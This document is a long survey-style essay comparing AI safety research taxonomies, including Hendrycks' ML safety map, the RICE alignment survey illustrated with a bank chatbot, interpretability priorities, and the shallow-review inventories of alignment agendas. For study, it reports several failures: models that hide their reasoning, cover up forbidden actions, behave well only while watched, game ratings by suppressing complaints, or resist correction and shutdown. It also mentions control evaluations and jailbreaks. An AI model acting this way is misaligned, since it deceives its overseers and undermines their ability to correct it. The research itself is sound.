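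The rule kept truthfulness off the map, because a model can become more truthful simply by knowing more. Hendrycks and Mazeika split truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (confidence that matches how often the model is right) and honesty, and counted only the last two as clear safety goals. They also objected to learning from people's preferences about tasks such as summarising or writing code, because users prefer smarter models. They wanted models to learn more lasting values, such as friendship and knowledge. This put them at odds with much of the alignment work of the time, which used human feedback on ordinary tasks to make models follow instructions.

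They answered three objections. The first was that researchers needed more capable models to study long-term problems. The reply was that plenty of neglected problems could be studied already, and that other people would supply the capabilities. The second came from teams that wanted to build powerful AI first because they trusted their own motives. The reply was that a lasting lead was highly doubtful and that the money would do more good in safety research. The third was that safety work would lead companies to release models too early. The reply was that many companies had no credible safety effort that could falsely reassure them, though this could change.

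Even with these answers, the rule gives too little weight to the size of effects. Suppose one project would remove a twentieth of all existential risk from AI and bring powerful systems forward by a day, while another would remove a thousandth and have no effect on timing. The strict rule ranks the second project higher. So does a ratio of safety to capabilities, which is infinite for the second project because the denominator is zero. Yet the first project is better unless that one day is extremely dangerous. The sensible test is the net effect on risk, which Hendrycks and Mazeika said was their aim, but it requires an estimate of how much harm a given acceleration does.

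Safety work can also speed up AI in ways the measurement doesn't capture. A company may hold back a chatbot because it states falsehoods confidently, then sell it once researchers have made it more honest. The model's score on a general test need not change, but the revenue can pay for a larger model. Conversely, a method that reduces capability passes easily by this measure but may go unused. Hendrycks and Woodside admitted that power-averseness would face this difficulty.

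Nate Soares also worried about acceleration but drew a less strict line. In *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities*, he asked people to stop pushing the frontier deliberately and for its own sake. He did not extend the request to alignment researchers whose work sometimes advances capabilities as a side effect, because he thought much alignment research could be entangled with capabilities. His request is easier to follow than the stricter rule, but it relies on people being honest about their purposes.

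*Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* discusses nearly the opposite policy, speeding up capabilities that would help safety more than they would hurt it. Its example is conceptual reasoning, which deals with questions, such as those in philosophy, for which nobody has an answer key. Hendrycks and Woodside also wanted machines that could do moral philosophy, but insisted that researchers build them from existing abilities without improving general reasoning or contemplation. It is hard to see how a machine could produce original moral philosophy without getting better at reasoning in general. The two conceded that poorly directed work on this problem could have large externalities.

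### Whether neutral wording keeps the original worry

There is some evidence that Hendrycks was right about his academic readers. Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, gave introductory readings to 28 researchers chosen at random from authors at three large machine learning conferences. The researchers preferred readings aimed at their own field, which tended to be more technical and less philosophical. Essays by Jacob Steinhardt, a coauthor of *Unsolved Problems*, did well, while work by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith that argues more directly that AI poses an existential risk did badly. But the readings also differed in style and length, so the ratings can't show that the researchers disliked the subject, and they don't measure what anyone went on to study.

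Hobbhahn (2022), in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, gave similar advice based on his conversations. He recommended starting with a technical problem, such as interpretability or uncontrollability, rather than with existential risk or alignment, and working from there. This differs slightly from the 2021 paper's approach, because a speaker can bring up existential risk later in the same conversation, while a reader of the paper might never come across the newsletter.

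The case against neutral wording is that people may take up a problem but not the reason for working on it. The best example, adversarial robustness, comes from Hendrycks and Woodside themselves. The problem had attracted many researchers, and one paper on it had more than 10,000 citations. But one criticism Hendrycks and Woodside listed was that mainstream research ignored large distortions and unforeseen attacks, which are the kinds that matter if a powerful system is searching for errors in a model of human values. Research on trojans had a similar weakness, since most of it was about making image classifiers give the wrong label.

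Hendrycks also described how other terms had lost their meaning. He said "safety" had come to mean the safety of self-driving cars, so some people switched to "alignment", which then came to mean making models serve business goals. The words he complained about began with a fairly definite connection to catastrophe, but a neutral phrase such as "anomaly detection" has none, so nobody would notice if people stopped using it with catastrophe in mind.

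One reply is that a good test can preserve the purpose of a problem even if the people working on it don't share that purpose. Hendrycks argued that trojans are useful practice for finding treacherous turns, because researchers who can't find behaviour that a person has hidden in a model have little hope of finding what a very capable AI has hidden. That is a good reason to work on trojans, but a detector might find every trojan that people know how to insert and still miss deception that arose in training. Someone who remembers the test's purpose therefore has to update it as models change.

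The map's critics and creators also disagreed about whether the original problem was one problem or many. *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, a review of a course built on the same four areas, welcomes the approach as practical but suggests that it may only reduce risk and gain time without fully solving the "hard problem" of alignment. Thomas Woodside, who had helped create the course, replied that its creators rejected that description and thought there were many hard problems, which researchers would have to work on repeatedly. If Woodside is right, little is lost by dividing the old worry into a dozen research problems. But if there is one central difficulty, such as getting a system more intelligent than people to pursue the right goals, thousands of new researchers could make progress on most of the twelve problems without getting closer to solving it.

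## The RICE survey of 2023: four objectives and a cycle of training and checking

In 2021 Hendrycks and his coauthors left existential risk implicit to avoid putting off machine learning researchers. Two years later Ji and colleagues, most of them at Peking University, discussed extinction in the opening pages of their survey of alignment research. They cited a public statement by leading AI scientists that reducing this risk should be a global priority, and a poll in which 36% of language processing researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. They cautioned that such poll results may depend on how the questions are worded.

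Ji and colleagues defined alignment as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. This definition covers much of what other taxonomies treat as separate from alignment. For example, the 2021 taxonomy lists robustness and alignment as separate areas of equal rank, while the survey includes robustness among the qualities an aligned system needs. The survey divides the subject twice, once by the qualities wanted in a system and once by the kinds of work people do to produce them.

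### Four qualities and four kinds of work

The qualities are known by the acronym RICE:

- Robustness: the system behaves as intended in unfamiliar situations and under attack. This applies to its objective as well as its competence.
- Interpretability: people can understand the system's decisions and intentions, and its reasoning is truthful and unconcealed.
- Controllability: people can direct the system and intervene when it goes wrong.
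- Ethicality: the system respects moral standards and the values of society, for instance by not discriminating against a group.

Ji and colleagues described the four objectives as intermediate goals that serve alignment, and did not rank them. But the objectives can conflict. If an operator tells a chatbot to treat one group of customers worse than the rest, obeying counts towards controllability but against ethicality. The four definitions contain no rule for choosing between the two.

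Askell and colleagues had already proposed a shorter standard for developers in 2021, under which a model should be helpful, honest and harmless. Ji and colleagues considered this a narrow definition of safety and wanted to add dimensions including controllability and robustness. The additions are useful because a chatbot can be honest and harmless in ordinary conversation and still fail under a jailbreak. RICE includes honesty under interpretability and harmlessness under ethicality, but it has no obvious place for helpfulness. A chatbot that politely refused every request could do fairly well on three of the four principles, and only controllability would count against it, because people couldn't direct it. The general definition of alignment does cover helpfulness, since such a chatbot isn't doing what its users intend.

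The survey's second division has four parts, called pillars. Learning from feedback and learning under distribution shift make up forward alignment, which means training a system to meet its requirements. Assurance and governance make up backward alignment, which means checking the trained system, setting rules for its development and use, and revising the requirements. Research on feedback studies how to judge and correct a system's response, with both the input and the response taken as given. Research on distribution shift examines whether good behaviour will last when the inputs change.

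### Once round the cycle with a bank's chatbot

Suppose a bank wants a chatbot to answer its customers. It first writes what Ji and colleagues call alignment requirements, which turn the four principles into measurable properties for a particular setting. The bank might require that the chatbot never reveal one customer's details to another, even under a jailbreak, and that it give the real reason when it turns down a complaint. The bank might also require that staff be able to take over any conversation, and that customers who write in dialect get advice as good as everyone else's.

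The bank then trains the chatbot on people's comparisons of pairs of answers. The survey describes three other kinds of feedback: labels, which give the correct answer; rewards, which score a single answer; and demonstrations, in which an expert does the task. People often find it easier to compare answers than to score them, but a comparison does not record how much better the preferred answer was. Ji and colleagues repeat an example in which one action is always worth 1, while another is worth 10 in 40% of cases and nothing otherwise. The second action is worth 4 on average, but the first wins 60% of the comparisons. A chatbot trained this way could learn to give every customer a bland answer, even if a bolder one would solve a hard problem 40% of the time.

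The bank's raters may have seen only calm, clear questions, whereas real customers are sometimes angry, confused or dishonest. If the chatbot has learned to win approval by any means instead of doing what the customer needs, the result may be goal misgeneralization. The bank can prepare the chatbot for real customers through adversarial training, which adds inputs that people or programs have designed to make the model fail. It can also change the learning algorithm so that good behaviour carries over better to new conditions.

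A more awkward case is auto-induced distribution shift, in which a system changes its own inputs in a way that raises its reward. The survey's example is a recommender system that shapes its users' tastes. The bank's chatbot might discourage complaints so effectively that unhappy customers stop writing, which would raise its average rating.

Assurance comes next. The bank runs standard safety tests and hires a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Suppose the team discovers that the chatbot gives account details to anyone who claims to work for the bank. Someone must have the authority to delay the release, which is a matter of governance. Ji and colleagues include governance, which covers rules within companies, outside audits and government regulation, because they think assurance alone can't account for real-world complexity.

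The bank then rewrites its requirements, changing "never reveal details to another customer" to "treat any claim of identity made in the chat as unverified", and uses them in the next round of training. It repeats the cycle until the chatbot is sufficiently aligned. Despite the name "backward alignment", Ji and colleagues want assurance and governance before, during and after training, and after release.

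The cycle depends heavily on the quality of the checks. Once the bank adds the red team's prompts to the training data, good answers to those prompts are no longer independent evidence of safety, so each round needs new attacks. A deceptively aligned chatbot, which behaves well only while it expects correction, would pass tests of its behaviour, and the bank would see no reason to revise anything. This problem was one of the reasons Ji and colleagues wanted methods for examining the model's internals.

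### Which methods serve which objectives

Ji and colleagues connected the two divisions with a table of 24 methods and activities, giving each one a primary or secondary mark for each objective it serves. Ten of the rows are below, with some names simplified.

| Pillar | Method or activity | Primary objectives | Secondary objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from feedback | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Controllability, ethicality | Robustness |
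| Learning from feedback | Debate | Controllability | Interpretability |
| Learning from feedback | Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Controllability | Robustness, interpretability, ethicality |
| Distribution shift | Adversarial training | Robustness | Controllability |
| Distribution shift | Cooperative training | Robustness, ethicality | None |
| Assurance | Tests for social concerns | Ethicality | Robustness, interpretability |
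| Assurance | Tests for extreme risks | Controllability | Interpretability, ethicality |
| Assurance | Red teaming | Robustness, ethicality | Controllability |
| Assurance | Interpretability research | Interpretability | Controllability |
| Governance | Government action | All four | None |

The marks show what a method is for, not how well it works. Debate between two systems before a human judge has controllability as its primary objective because it is a method of scalable oversight, and interpretability as its secondary objective, presumably because each system has a reason to expose the other's bad reasoning. The table does not show whether judges reach the right verdict. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a system treats a person's goal as unknown and learns about it by working with that person. This is the only method outside governance marked under every objective, although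 chatbot developers have relied far more on human feedback.

Some of the marks are hard to explain. Ji and colleagues describe red teaming as a key component of adversarial training, and the two can use the same hostile prompts. Yet they mark ethicality as a primary objective of red teaming and leave it unmarked for adversarial training. If the bank's red team finds prompts that make the chatbot insult customers, training on those prompts should make it more ethical as well as more robust. The difference may come from the older use of adversarial training on image classifiers, where ethics seldom arose.

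The five governance rows are the least informative. They cover governments, industry, third parties, international governance and the governance of open-source models, and each has a primary mark under all four objectives. They account for 20 of the table's 42 primary marks but do not distinguish one kind of governance from another. Particular policies would have been easier to tell apart. For example, a law giving customers a right to an explanation mainly serves interpretability, while a rule requiring every system to have an off-switch serves controllability.

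The table is more useful for tests. Tests for social concerns mainly serve ethicality, and tests for extreme risks mainly serve controllability. The first group covers problems such as bias, which DeepMind included in its 2021 list of social harms, and the second is closer to DeepMind's list of misalignments. The survey reasonably places both under assurance, since the same people can run both on the same model before its release.

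Interpretability is the only name that appears in both divisions, as a quality of the system in one and a research method in the other. Outside governance, hardly anything else in the table has interpretability as a primary objective. Successful interpretability research lets people understand the model, but this is not quite the same as the model being open about its reasoning, because a method may reveal concealment without reducing it.

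### From inner and outer alignment to kinds of work

Ji and colleagues intended their four pillars partly to replace the division between outer alignment, which concerns the objective used in training, and inner alignment, which concerns the objective the model learns. They repeated the criticisms that people understood these terms differently and that the division created unnecessary difficulties by singling out problems researchers might not need to solve. A developer may be able to get good behaviour from a model without first writing a perfect objective and then making the model adopt it exactly.

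Other researchers had tried to make the division between outer and inner failures more precise by naming their causes, goal misspecification for outer failures and goal misgeneralization for inner ones. Ji and colleagues named their categories after types of work, because they wanted the categories to match specific practices at specific stages of a system's life. Learning from feedback corresponds roughly to the first cause and learning under distribution shift to the second, while assurance and governance cover matters that the older division left out.

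This is a better way to sort papers, since it is usually easier to tell whether a paper is about adversarial training than whether it is about inner alignment. It is less helpful for diagnosing a failure, because a list of methods does not show whether the bank's raters rewarded harmful advice or the chatbot learned the wrong goal from good ratings.

The change also separated ideas that had been grouped together in 2019. The survey places goal misgeneralization under distribution shift and discusses deceptive alignment when explaining why interpretability is an objective. Mesa-optimization, in which a trained model itself searches for ways to achieve an objective, became one of several "double edge components", features that could make future systems more capable but also more dangerous. The others include situational awareness, broadly scoped goals and access to more resources. In this account,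 reward hacking and goal misgeneralization are the basic failures, and mesa-optimization makes them worse. This gives mesa-optimization a much smaller role than it had for Hubinger and colleagues, who treated it as the source of a separate problem.

The survey lists corrigibility, meaning that a system does not resist correction or shutdown, under controllability, along with scalable oversight. Scalable oversight applies mainly during training, while corrigibility matters mainly after release. The table of methods has rows for several scalable oversight methods but none for corrigibility. The survey mentions corrigibility again briefly in a passage on theory, among attempts to state alignment problems mathematically.

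Agent foundations, the attempt to build a rigorous theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about, appears only in the same passage. Ji and colleagues mention its work on value learning and on logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows, such as a distant digit of pi. They say that theorists often propose new directions and give practical research a foundation. But their structure has no pillar for agent foundations, and a cycle of training and checking has no obvious stage for it. Because they chose to base the pillars on practices, agent foundations is peripheral in their structure, however important it may be.

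Ji and colleagues put malicious use and competition between developers at the edge of alignment. They reason that a system that does what a criminal wants is aligned with its user, even though it seriously threatens everyone else. Their example of robustness complicates this, because they write that an aligned language model ought to refuse harmful requests and that jailbreaks can make it comply. Suppose a criminal asks a bank's chatbot for help with a fraud. If the chatbot helps only after a jailbreak, that is a failure of robustness and therefore of alignment. If it helps when the criminal simply asks, then by the survey's reasoning about malicious use, this might not be a failure of alignment at all, although the second chatbot is clearly worse. Specifying whose intentions and values count would resolve the problem. Ji and colleagues come close to this when they distinguish alignment with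 a user from alignment with universally held values, and they admit that the boundary between alignment and safety has blurred.

### Later versions and later uses of the terms

Ji and colleagues promised to keep updating the survey, and had released a fourth version by February 2024. That version has a section on weak-to-strong generalization, the question of whether a weaker supervisor can bring out the full abilities of a stronger model. OpenAI published the work that gave the topic its name in December 2023, so the section must be a later addition. It fits easily under learning from feedback, where it comes after scalable oversight, but the table of methods has no row for it.

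Later writers have borrowed the survey's terms, sometimes with different meanings. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) limits its scope to forward alignment but excludes learning under distribution shift, which is half of forward alignment in the survey. It describes backward alignment as monitoring, adversarial testing and governance controls that reduce harm even when a system is imperfectly aligned. Compared with the survey, this description puts more weight on containing a flawed system and less on improving its requirements for the next round.

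*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) departs further from the original by defining forward alignment as what happens in training before deployment, and backward alignment as changing a trained model's parameters during or after deployment. It separates the two by when they happen, whereas Ji and colleagues separated training a system from checking or governing it. If the bank's auditors examine a chatbot and leave it unchanged, they have done backward alignment under the survey's definition but not under the newer one. Retraining the chatbot after its release is forward alignment in the survey and backward alignment in the 2025 paper.

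*Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the terms "forward" and "backward" alignment to support a proposal to keep the component that scores behaviour separate from the model that acts, so that different institutions can inspect, certify and reuse it. The paper presents this as a way to turn backward alignment from "passive evaluation" into engineering. But backward alignment in the survey already includes using the results to revise the requirements for the next round of training. Ji and colleagues had criticised the terms "inner" and "outer" partly because people used them differently, and within three years people were using "forward" and "backward" differently too.

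Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024) make a more philosophical criticism in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*. They accept that methods such as learning from human feedback may gradually produce systems that do better on the four RICE objectives, but they regard this improvement as a side effect of training and call the result weak alignment. Strong alignment requires a system to understand what human values are, reason about people's intentions and represent the effects of actions.

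The distinction matters most for values that are hard to define. A developer can protect privacy fairly well by listing the kinds of personal data that a system must not disclose, even if the system doesn't understand why privacy matters, but nobody can list all the ways to violate someone's dignity. Khamassi and colleagues therefore tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot on questions where dignity or well-being was at stake. One question was whether a policeman in late nineteenth-century South Africa violated an Indian man's dignity by ordering him off the pavement. All three systems did well on this question and on two others that named the value explicitly.

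They did much worse on four scenarios in which the value was only implicit. ChatGPT failed all four, Copilot passed one, and Gemini had mixed results on two and failed the others. The results are weak evidence about current systems because there were few scenarios and the models date from 2023 and early 2024. They are still a fair example of how a model can give a standard account of dignity and then overlook it when nobody mentions the word.

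That failure fits within RICE, since a chatbot that respects dignity only when a user names it is ethical in familiar cases but not robust in unfamiliar ones. Khamassi and colleagues add a diagnosis, that the system lacks understanding, which gives a reason to doubt that more of the same training will help. They may be right, but understanding would not be enough either. They concede that a system could meet all three conditions and still be misaligned because it ranks values differently, and they note that people who are very good at interpreting dignity have sometimes reserved it for one ethnic group. The name "strong alignment" is therefore slightly misleading, because a badly motivated system could also have the abilities it refers to.

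### Interpretability as a goal and as a tool

The survey's double use of interpretability, which seemed a minor untidiness in 2023, has become a practical question because teams have had to decide how much understanding of a model to aim for. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking the networks into interpretable components and describing how these work together. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind had already made a similar move, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a change from ambitious reverse-engineering to directly solving problems that matter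 for the safe arrival of AGI.

One of Lindsey's reasons is that models are getting harder to monitor from the outside. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to this.

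In the survey's terms, interpretability has declined as a quality of these models, since more of their reasoning is concealed, but has improved as a method. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe the model's internal activity in ordinary words and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from that description. Both copies are rewarded according to the accuracy of the reconstruction. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, auditors used the method to find cases where the model had apparently detected that it was being tested but had not mentioned this in its output.

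A tool of this kind is much easier to evaluate than progress towards full understanding. Researchers can train a model to be misaligned and measure whether investigators with the tool discover what is wrong with the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran such a test with AI agents as the investigators, and the agents with the tool did better than those without it. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a neural network is fully understood. Hendrycks also favoured narrower problems in 2021.

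Interpretability works better as a tool for organising research, but it still makes sense as a goal when setting requirements for developers. Suppose the bank can choose between two equally capable chatbots, one that writes out its reasoning faithfully and one that does most of its reasoning internally. A team that treats interpretability only as a tool would take either chatbot and try to inspect it, while a bank that includes interpretability among its alignment requirements would have a reason to reject the second. That reason is fairly strong at present, because the training of these autoencoders does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful.

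## Inventories of what researchers were doing, 2022–2024

Between 2022 and 2024, some people made inventories by collecting existing research and then looking for categories in it. Ji and colleagues, in their RICE survey, first decided what an aligned system should be like and then sorted the literature to fit. The inventories devote much more space to theory than the RICE survey does, and some estimate how many people work on each topic.

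### Five clusters found by an algorithm

In *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner and colleagues observed that alignment researchers published in many places for speed, which made the field hard for newcomers to understand. They collected academic preprints, posts from the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for alignment researchers) and material from smaller sources, along with other writing as a baseline. Output had grown rapidly since 2012, and a few people had written a large share of the forum's posts.

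To group the articles, they used SPECTER, a language model that converts a scientific text into a long list of numbers. Its developers trained it to give similar lists to papers that cite each other, so related papers end up close together, like neighbouring points on a chart. A standard algorithm called k-means then divided the points into five groups. It starts with five provisional centres and assigns each article to the nearest one. Then it moves each centre to the average position of its articles, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Kirchner and colleagues named the results as follows:

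- Agent alignment: systems that act in an environment, usually after reinforcement learning.
- Alignment foundations: attempts to clarify the basic concepts of the field.
- Tool alignment: systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models.
- AI governance: how societies should handle the arrival of advanced AI.
- Value alignment: learning what people prefer and stopping systems from acting against it.

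Foundations have their own cluster here, but robustness and monitoring, two of the four areas in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, do not. The choice of texts probably explains part of this, since a collection that draws heavily on the Alignment Forum will contain many texts on the topics people like to discuss there.

Kirchner and colleagues got five clusters because the k-means algorithm returns as many groups as the researcher requests. Requesting four or eight would have produced a different map from the same articles. They chose the names after the algorithm had run, and called them putative. An article on whether a language model would resist being shut down, for example, could belong under tools or agents by the definitions above, but the algorithm places it by its resemblance to other texts, without using the definitions. The names are therefore a rough guide to what is in each cluster,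 not rules for what belongs there.

### Sorting by agenda

*(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, an inventory from 2022, sorted the field by research group and gave head counts. One entry listed about ten people on a project to measure whether models are truthful. Sorting by group makes counting easy, but it separates groups working on the same thing.

*Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023), which Gavin Leech of the research firm Arb compiled for the forum LessWrong, listed work by agenda, meaning a line of research that may involve one person or several organisations. Leech made the list in the belief that nobody can improve the allocation of resources without knowing the current one, and thought older overviews were little help because the field's live agendas had changed completely in five years.

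technicalities, Stag and colleagues (2024), three of whom used pen names, updated it in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*. They spent only about an hour on each entry. A typical entry has a one-sentence summary, a theory of change (how the work is supposed to reduce risk), some researchers' names, an estimate of full-time staff, recent outputs, published critiques and funding. The entry on control evaluations, for instance, describes secretly replacing a model with one that is trying to cause harm, to see whether a developer's safeguards catch it. It lists nine full-time staff and about $6.4 million in announced funding.

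Each 2024 entry also has a "target case", which records how difficult alignment would have to be for the work to matter. In the optimistic case, models' written reasoning is faithful and dangerous abilities are harder to achieve than alignment. In the worst case, models seek power and deceive people without any practice. Control evaluations target the worst case. The 2023 edition instead included five questions proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, such as whether a group could keep secrets. Leech left the answers blank to remind readers how little they knew about each other. The compilers dropped the questions as clutter the next year.

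The top-level headings changed with each edition:

| Edition | Headings |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Understand existing models; Control the thing; Make AI solve it; Theory; Labs with miscellaneous efforts |
| 2024 | Understand existing models; Control the thing; Safety by design; Make AI solve it; Theory; Miscellaneous |
| 2025 | Labs; Black-box safety; White-box safety; Safety by construction; Make AI solve it; Theory; Multi-agent first; Evals |

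None of the editions has a heading for alignment. The 2024 compilers explained that much of the interpretability research, which they filed under understanding, is aimed at alignment or control. They also admitted that a lot of the best work was under "Miscellaneous", which suggested to them that their categories were wrong or that the field doesn't have a tree structure.

### Evaluations, and what the staff estimates are worth

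Evaluations test what a trained model can do and how it tends to behave. In 2023 they had one main entry, with an estimated 13 staff at ARC Evals (later renamed METR) and about 50 elsewhere. Leech put the resources for evaluations at very roughly $20 million, excluding new government efforts. By 2024 an estimated 100-plus staff worked on them, with funding from "basically everyone". The theory of change was that companies and regulators need to know when models gain dangerous abilities so they can tighten security in time. But the compilers wrote that evaluations were arguably just a useful input to safety work, rather than safety work in themselves.

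The 2025 edition made evaluations a top-level heading with a dozen agendas. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* (2025) lists 34 papers on general capabilities, 13 on autonomy and 6 on weapons of mass destruction, among others. Red teaming, a separate entry in earlier years, is now under the same heading, with another 57 outputs.

Estimates for other agendas show how unevenly people were spread:

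| Agenda | Full-time staff, 2023 | Full-time staff, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Improving models by training on their outputs | About 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
| Evaluations | About 63 | More than 100 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | About 80 | More than 100 |
| Control evaluations | About 10 | 9 |
| The learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical theory of agents | 2 | 3 |
| Brain circuits behind human social instincts | 1 | 1 |
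| Formal boundaries between an agent and its environment | 1 | 0.5 |

These figures are precise enough to distinguish a thousand people from three, but not to measure growth. The 2023 entry for mechanistic interpretability covered only attempts to fully reconstruct a model's algorithms, while the 2024 entry was a catch-all. Adding the rows together could also count the same staff or money twice. Apollo Research appears among the evaluators and also has its own entry with 10 to 50 staff, and in 2023 Redwood Research's whole budget of $5.3 million appeared under two agendas.

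The 2025 figures are no steadier. The compilers put the first row at more than 500 "in some sense", about half the earlier figure, though they thought the field was growing by around 20% a year. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) lists 2 to 20 staff for that topic, down from 10 to 50 in 2024. Some people may have moved to other work, but a different guess or a narrower definition would produce the same drop.

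### Thirteen "orthodox" problems

From 2024 the compilers also guessed which long-standing alignment problems each agenda would help with if it succeeded. They took the problems from a list that David "davidad" Dalrymple published in August 2023, and called them "orthodox" because the list represents one view of the field. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) gives the number of agendas for each problem. In the table, a "pivotal process" is a course of action big enough to prevent an AI catastrophe.

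| Problem, in simplified wording | Agendas in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Goals misgeneralize in new conditions | 29 |
| A superintelligence can fool human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence can hack software supervisors | 13 |
| Very different goals lead to the same subgoals, such as gaining resources | 8 |
| A confined system might escape | 8 |
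| Agents have reasons to resist correction | 6 |
| Pivotal processes should be fair and sane | 4 |
| People can't bargain with a superintelligence as equals | 3 |
| Humanlike minds aren't necessarily safe | 3 |
| Somebody else may release an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| Pivotal processes need dangerous capabilities | 1 |
| Pivotal processes may need plans too complex to understand | 0 |

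The first three problems account for 79 of the 128 matches, but the low counts for the others don't all indicate neglect. The compilers left out policy and governance, and said in 2024 that this put the problems about pivotal processes and other people's systems largely outside their scope, so a zero for either would be unsurprising. The count of six agendas for resistance to correction is more informative, because corrigibility is the kind of technical work the review set out to find.

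The table also counts agendas rather than people, and in 2024 it left out most of the staff. The compilers matched two of the largest efforts in the inventory, with more than 1,100 staff between them, to none of the thirteen problems. For evaluations, they answered "none; a barometer for risk", and for training models on their outputs, they wrote that the agenda implicitly questions the whole framing. Someone who accepts Dalrymple's list could conclude that most of the field was working on the wrong things, while someone who thinks present training methods will scale could equally conclude that the list was out of date.

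A match also reflects what researchers hope an agenda will do. Guaranteed safe AI, which would require a system to prove that its recommended actions are safe, matched five problems in 2024. It was likely to score well because Dalrymple is one of its leading researchers and the list was titled as an account of how he hoped to solve the problems. The guesses could also change quickly. Activation engineering, which steers a model by altering its internal activity, matched five problems in 2024 but only one in 2025.

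### The 2025 edition

Arb Research published the third edition in December 2025, with about 800 links, up from about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. The compilers said that they had looked harder and that the field had grown. At their growth estimate of 20% a year, 300 links would have become only about 360, so most of the increase probably came from looking harder. They searched systematically for papers on alignment, processed more than 3,000 candidate links, and spent about two hours on each entry.

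The compilers also replaced the split between understanding and controlling models with one between black-box methods, which work with a model's inputs and outputs, and white-box methods, which examine its internals. This makes many papers easier to sort, since a reader can usually see whether the researchers looked inside the model but may have to guess whether they wanted to understand it or control it. Some work is still hard to place, because removing dangerous knowledge from a model and detecting lies can each involve both kinds of method. New sections include ones on written specifications of a model's behaviour, character training, and systems with several agents. They stopped collecting public funding figures.

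### Small theories and missing academics

The inventories are most useful for theory, because they give a theory with two researchers the same form of entry as an agenda with a thousand. Eleven of the 2024 entries under theory concern agency, corrigibility and the concepts that AI systems use. The compilers estimated that these had between 14 and 86 full-time staff altogether, fewer than evaluations alone. A survey that gave space in proportion to the number of papers would give them only a paragraph, and Anwar and colleagues left agent foundations out of their 2024 agenda.

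An entry can also bring scrutiny. The 2023 edition mentioned a neglected result on corrigibility by Koen Holtman, and his paper then got a closer reading than it had before. One reader worked through the long paper in the comments and concluded that Holtman's final design would give an agent an incentive to press its own shutdown button. Holtman disagreed, citing the simulations and a proof in the paper. They didn't settle the question.

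A line of work generally appears in the inventory only if somebody describes it as an agenda. In 2023, Leech's only criterion was having heard of the work and knowing that at least one person had recently been doing it. The 2024 compilers said that listing agendas excluded exploratory research without a manifesto, and called their criterion for inclusion "vibes". The study of human social instincts, a one-person agenda, was in the first edition but was initially missing from the second. The compilers restored it after its researcher, Steve Byrnes, mentioned the omission in the comments, a remedy unavailable to anyone who never read LessWrong.

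In 2023, one commenter complained more broadly of "LessWrong bias", arguing that many academics studied cooperation and governance and that listing only projects familiar to the site's readers reinforced a bubble. The commenter also pointed to 16 projects on safe learning systems that the US National Science Foundation had funded with $250,000 to $800,000 each. Leech replied that including governance would lengthen an already unmanageable post, and that only one of the funded researchers seemed to be doing work relevant to AGI. The commenter answered that most of the abstracts looked relevant, and that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, had helped to assess the proposals.

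The commenter had the stronger argument, since an inventory of existing work should leave out its compilers' views about what matters for AGI. The compilers seem to have partly accepted the point. In 2024 they gave the programme an entry, listing more than ten staff and $18 million in grants, and searched academic conferences for work that never appeared on the forums.

Other corrections were smaller. Alex Altair, who runs a small theoretical group, objected to the compilers' claim that its work would help with one particular problem. Altair said the work was meant to clarify the nature of the problems, and the compilers replaced their guess with that description. Another critic thought they shouldn't publish the review because people would take its length as a sign of lots of progress. The compilers disagreed, but warned at the top of the 2024 edition that activity is not the same as progress.

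Automation has not yet removed the need for this kind of checking. For the 2025 edition, the compilers used language models to filter links and extract details, one simple task at a time. They said they reviewed the results closely, but a member of the consultancy AE Studio found that the entry on the firm's work listed three outputs under titles that didn't exist. The compilers also tried using AI to rebuild their categories from the papers themselves, much as Kirchner and colleagues had done with clustering, but the results weren't very good and they went back to making the categories by hand.

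## Foundational Challenges (2024): eighteen problems particular to language models

*Foundational Challenges*, published by Anwar and colleagues in April 2024, describes what researchers still needed to find out before anyone could show that a language model was safe. The inventories, by contrast, recorded what people were already working on. The paper has 42 authors, nearly all at universities, and runs to about 100 pages before the references. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a peer-reviewed journal, published it that September.

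Anwar and colleagues called a challenge foundational if assuring safety would be very difficult without overcoming it. They avoided speculation and favoured challenges that were ready for research and relevant to harms from current or forthcoming models. They identified eighteen, in three groups.

| Group | Subject of the challenge | What is wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific understanding | Learning from the prompt | Nobody can fully explain how models do it |
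| Scientific understanding | Capabilities | The term has no agreed definition, and tests measure it badly |
| Scientific understanding | Scale | It is hard to predict what a larger model will be able to do |
| Scientific understanding | Reasoning | Some limits may be permanent and others temporary |
| Scientific understanding | Agents | Models that act by themselves bring new risks |
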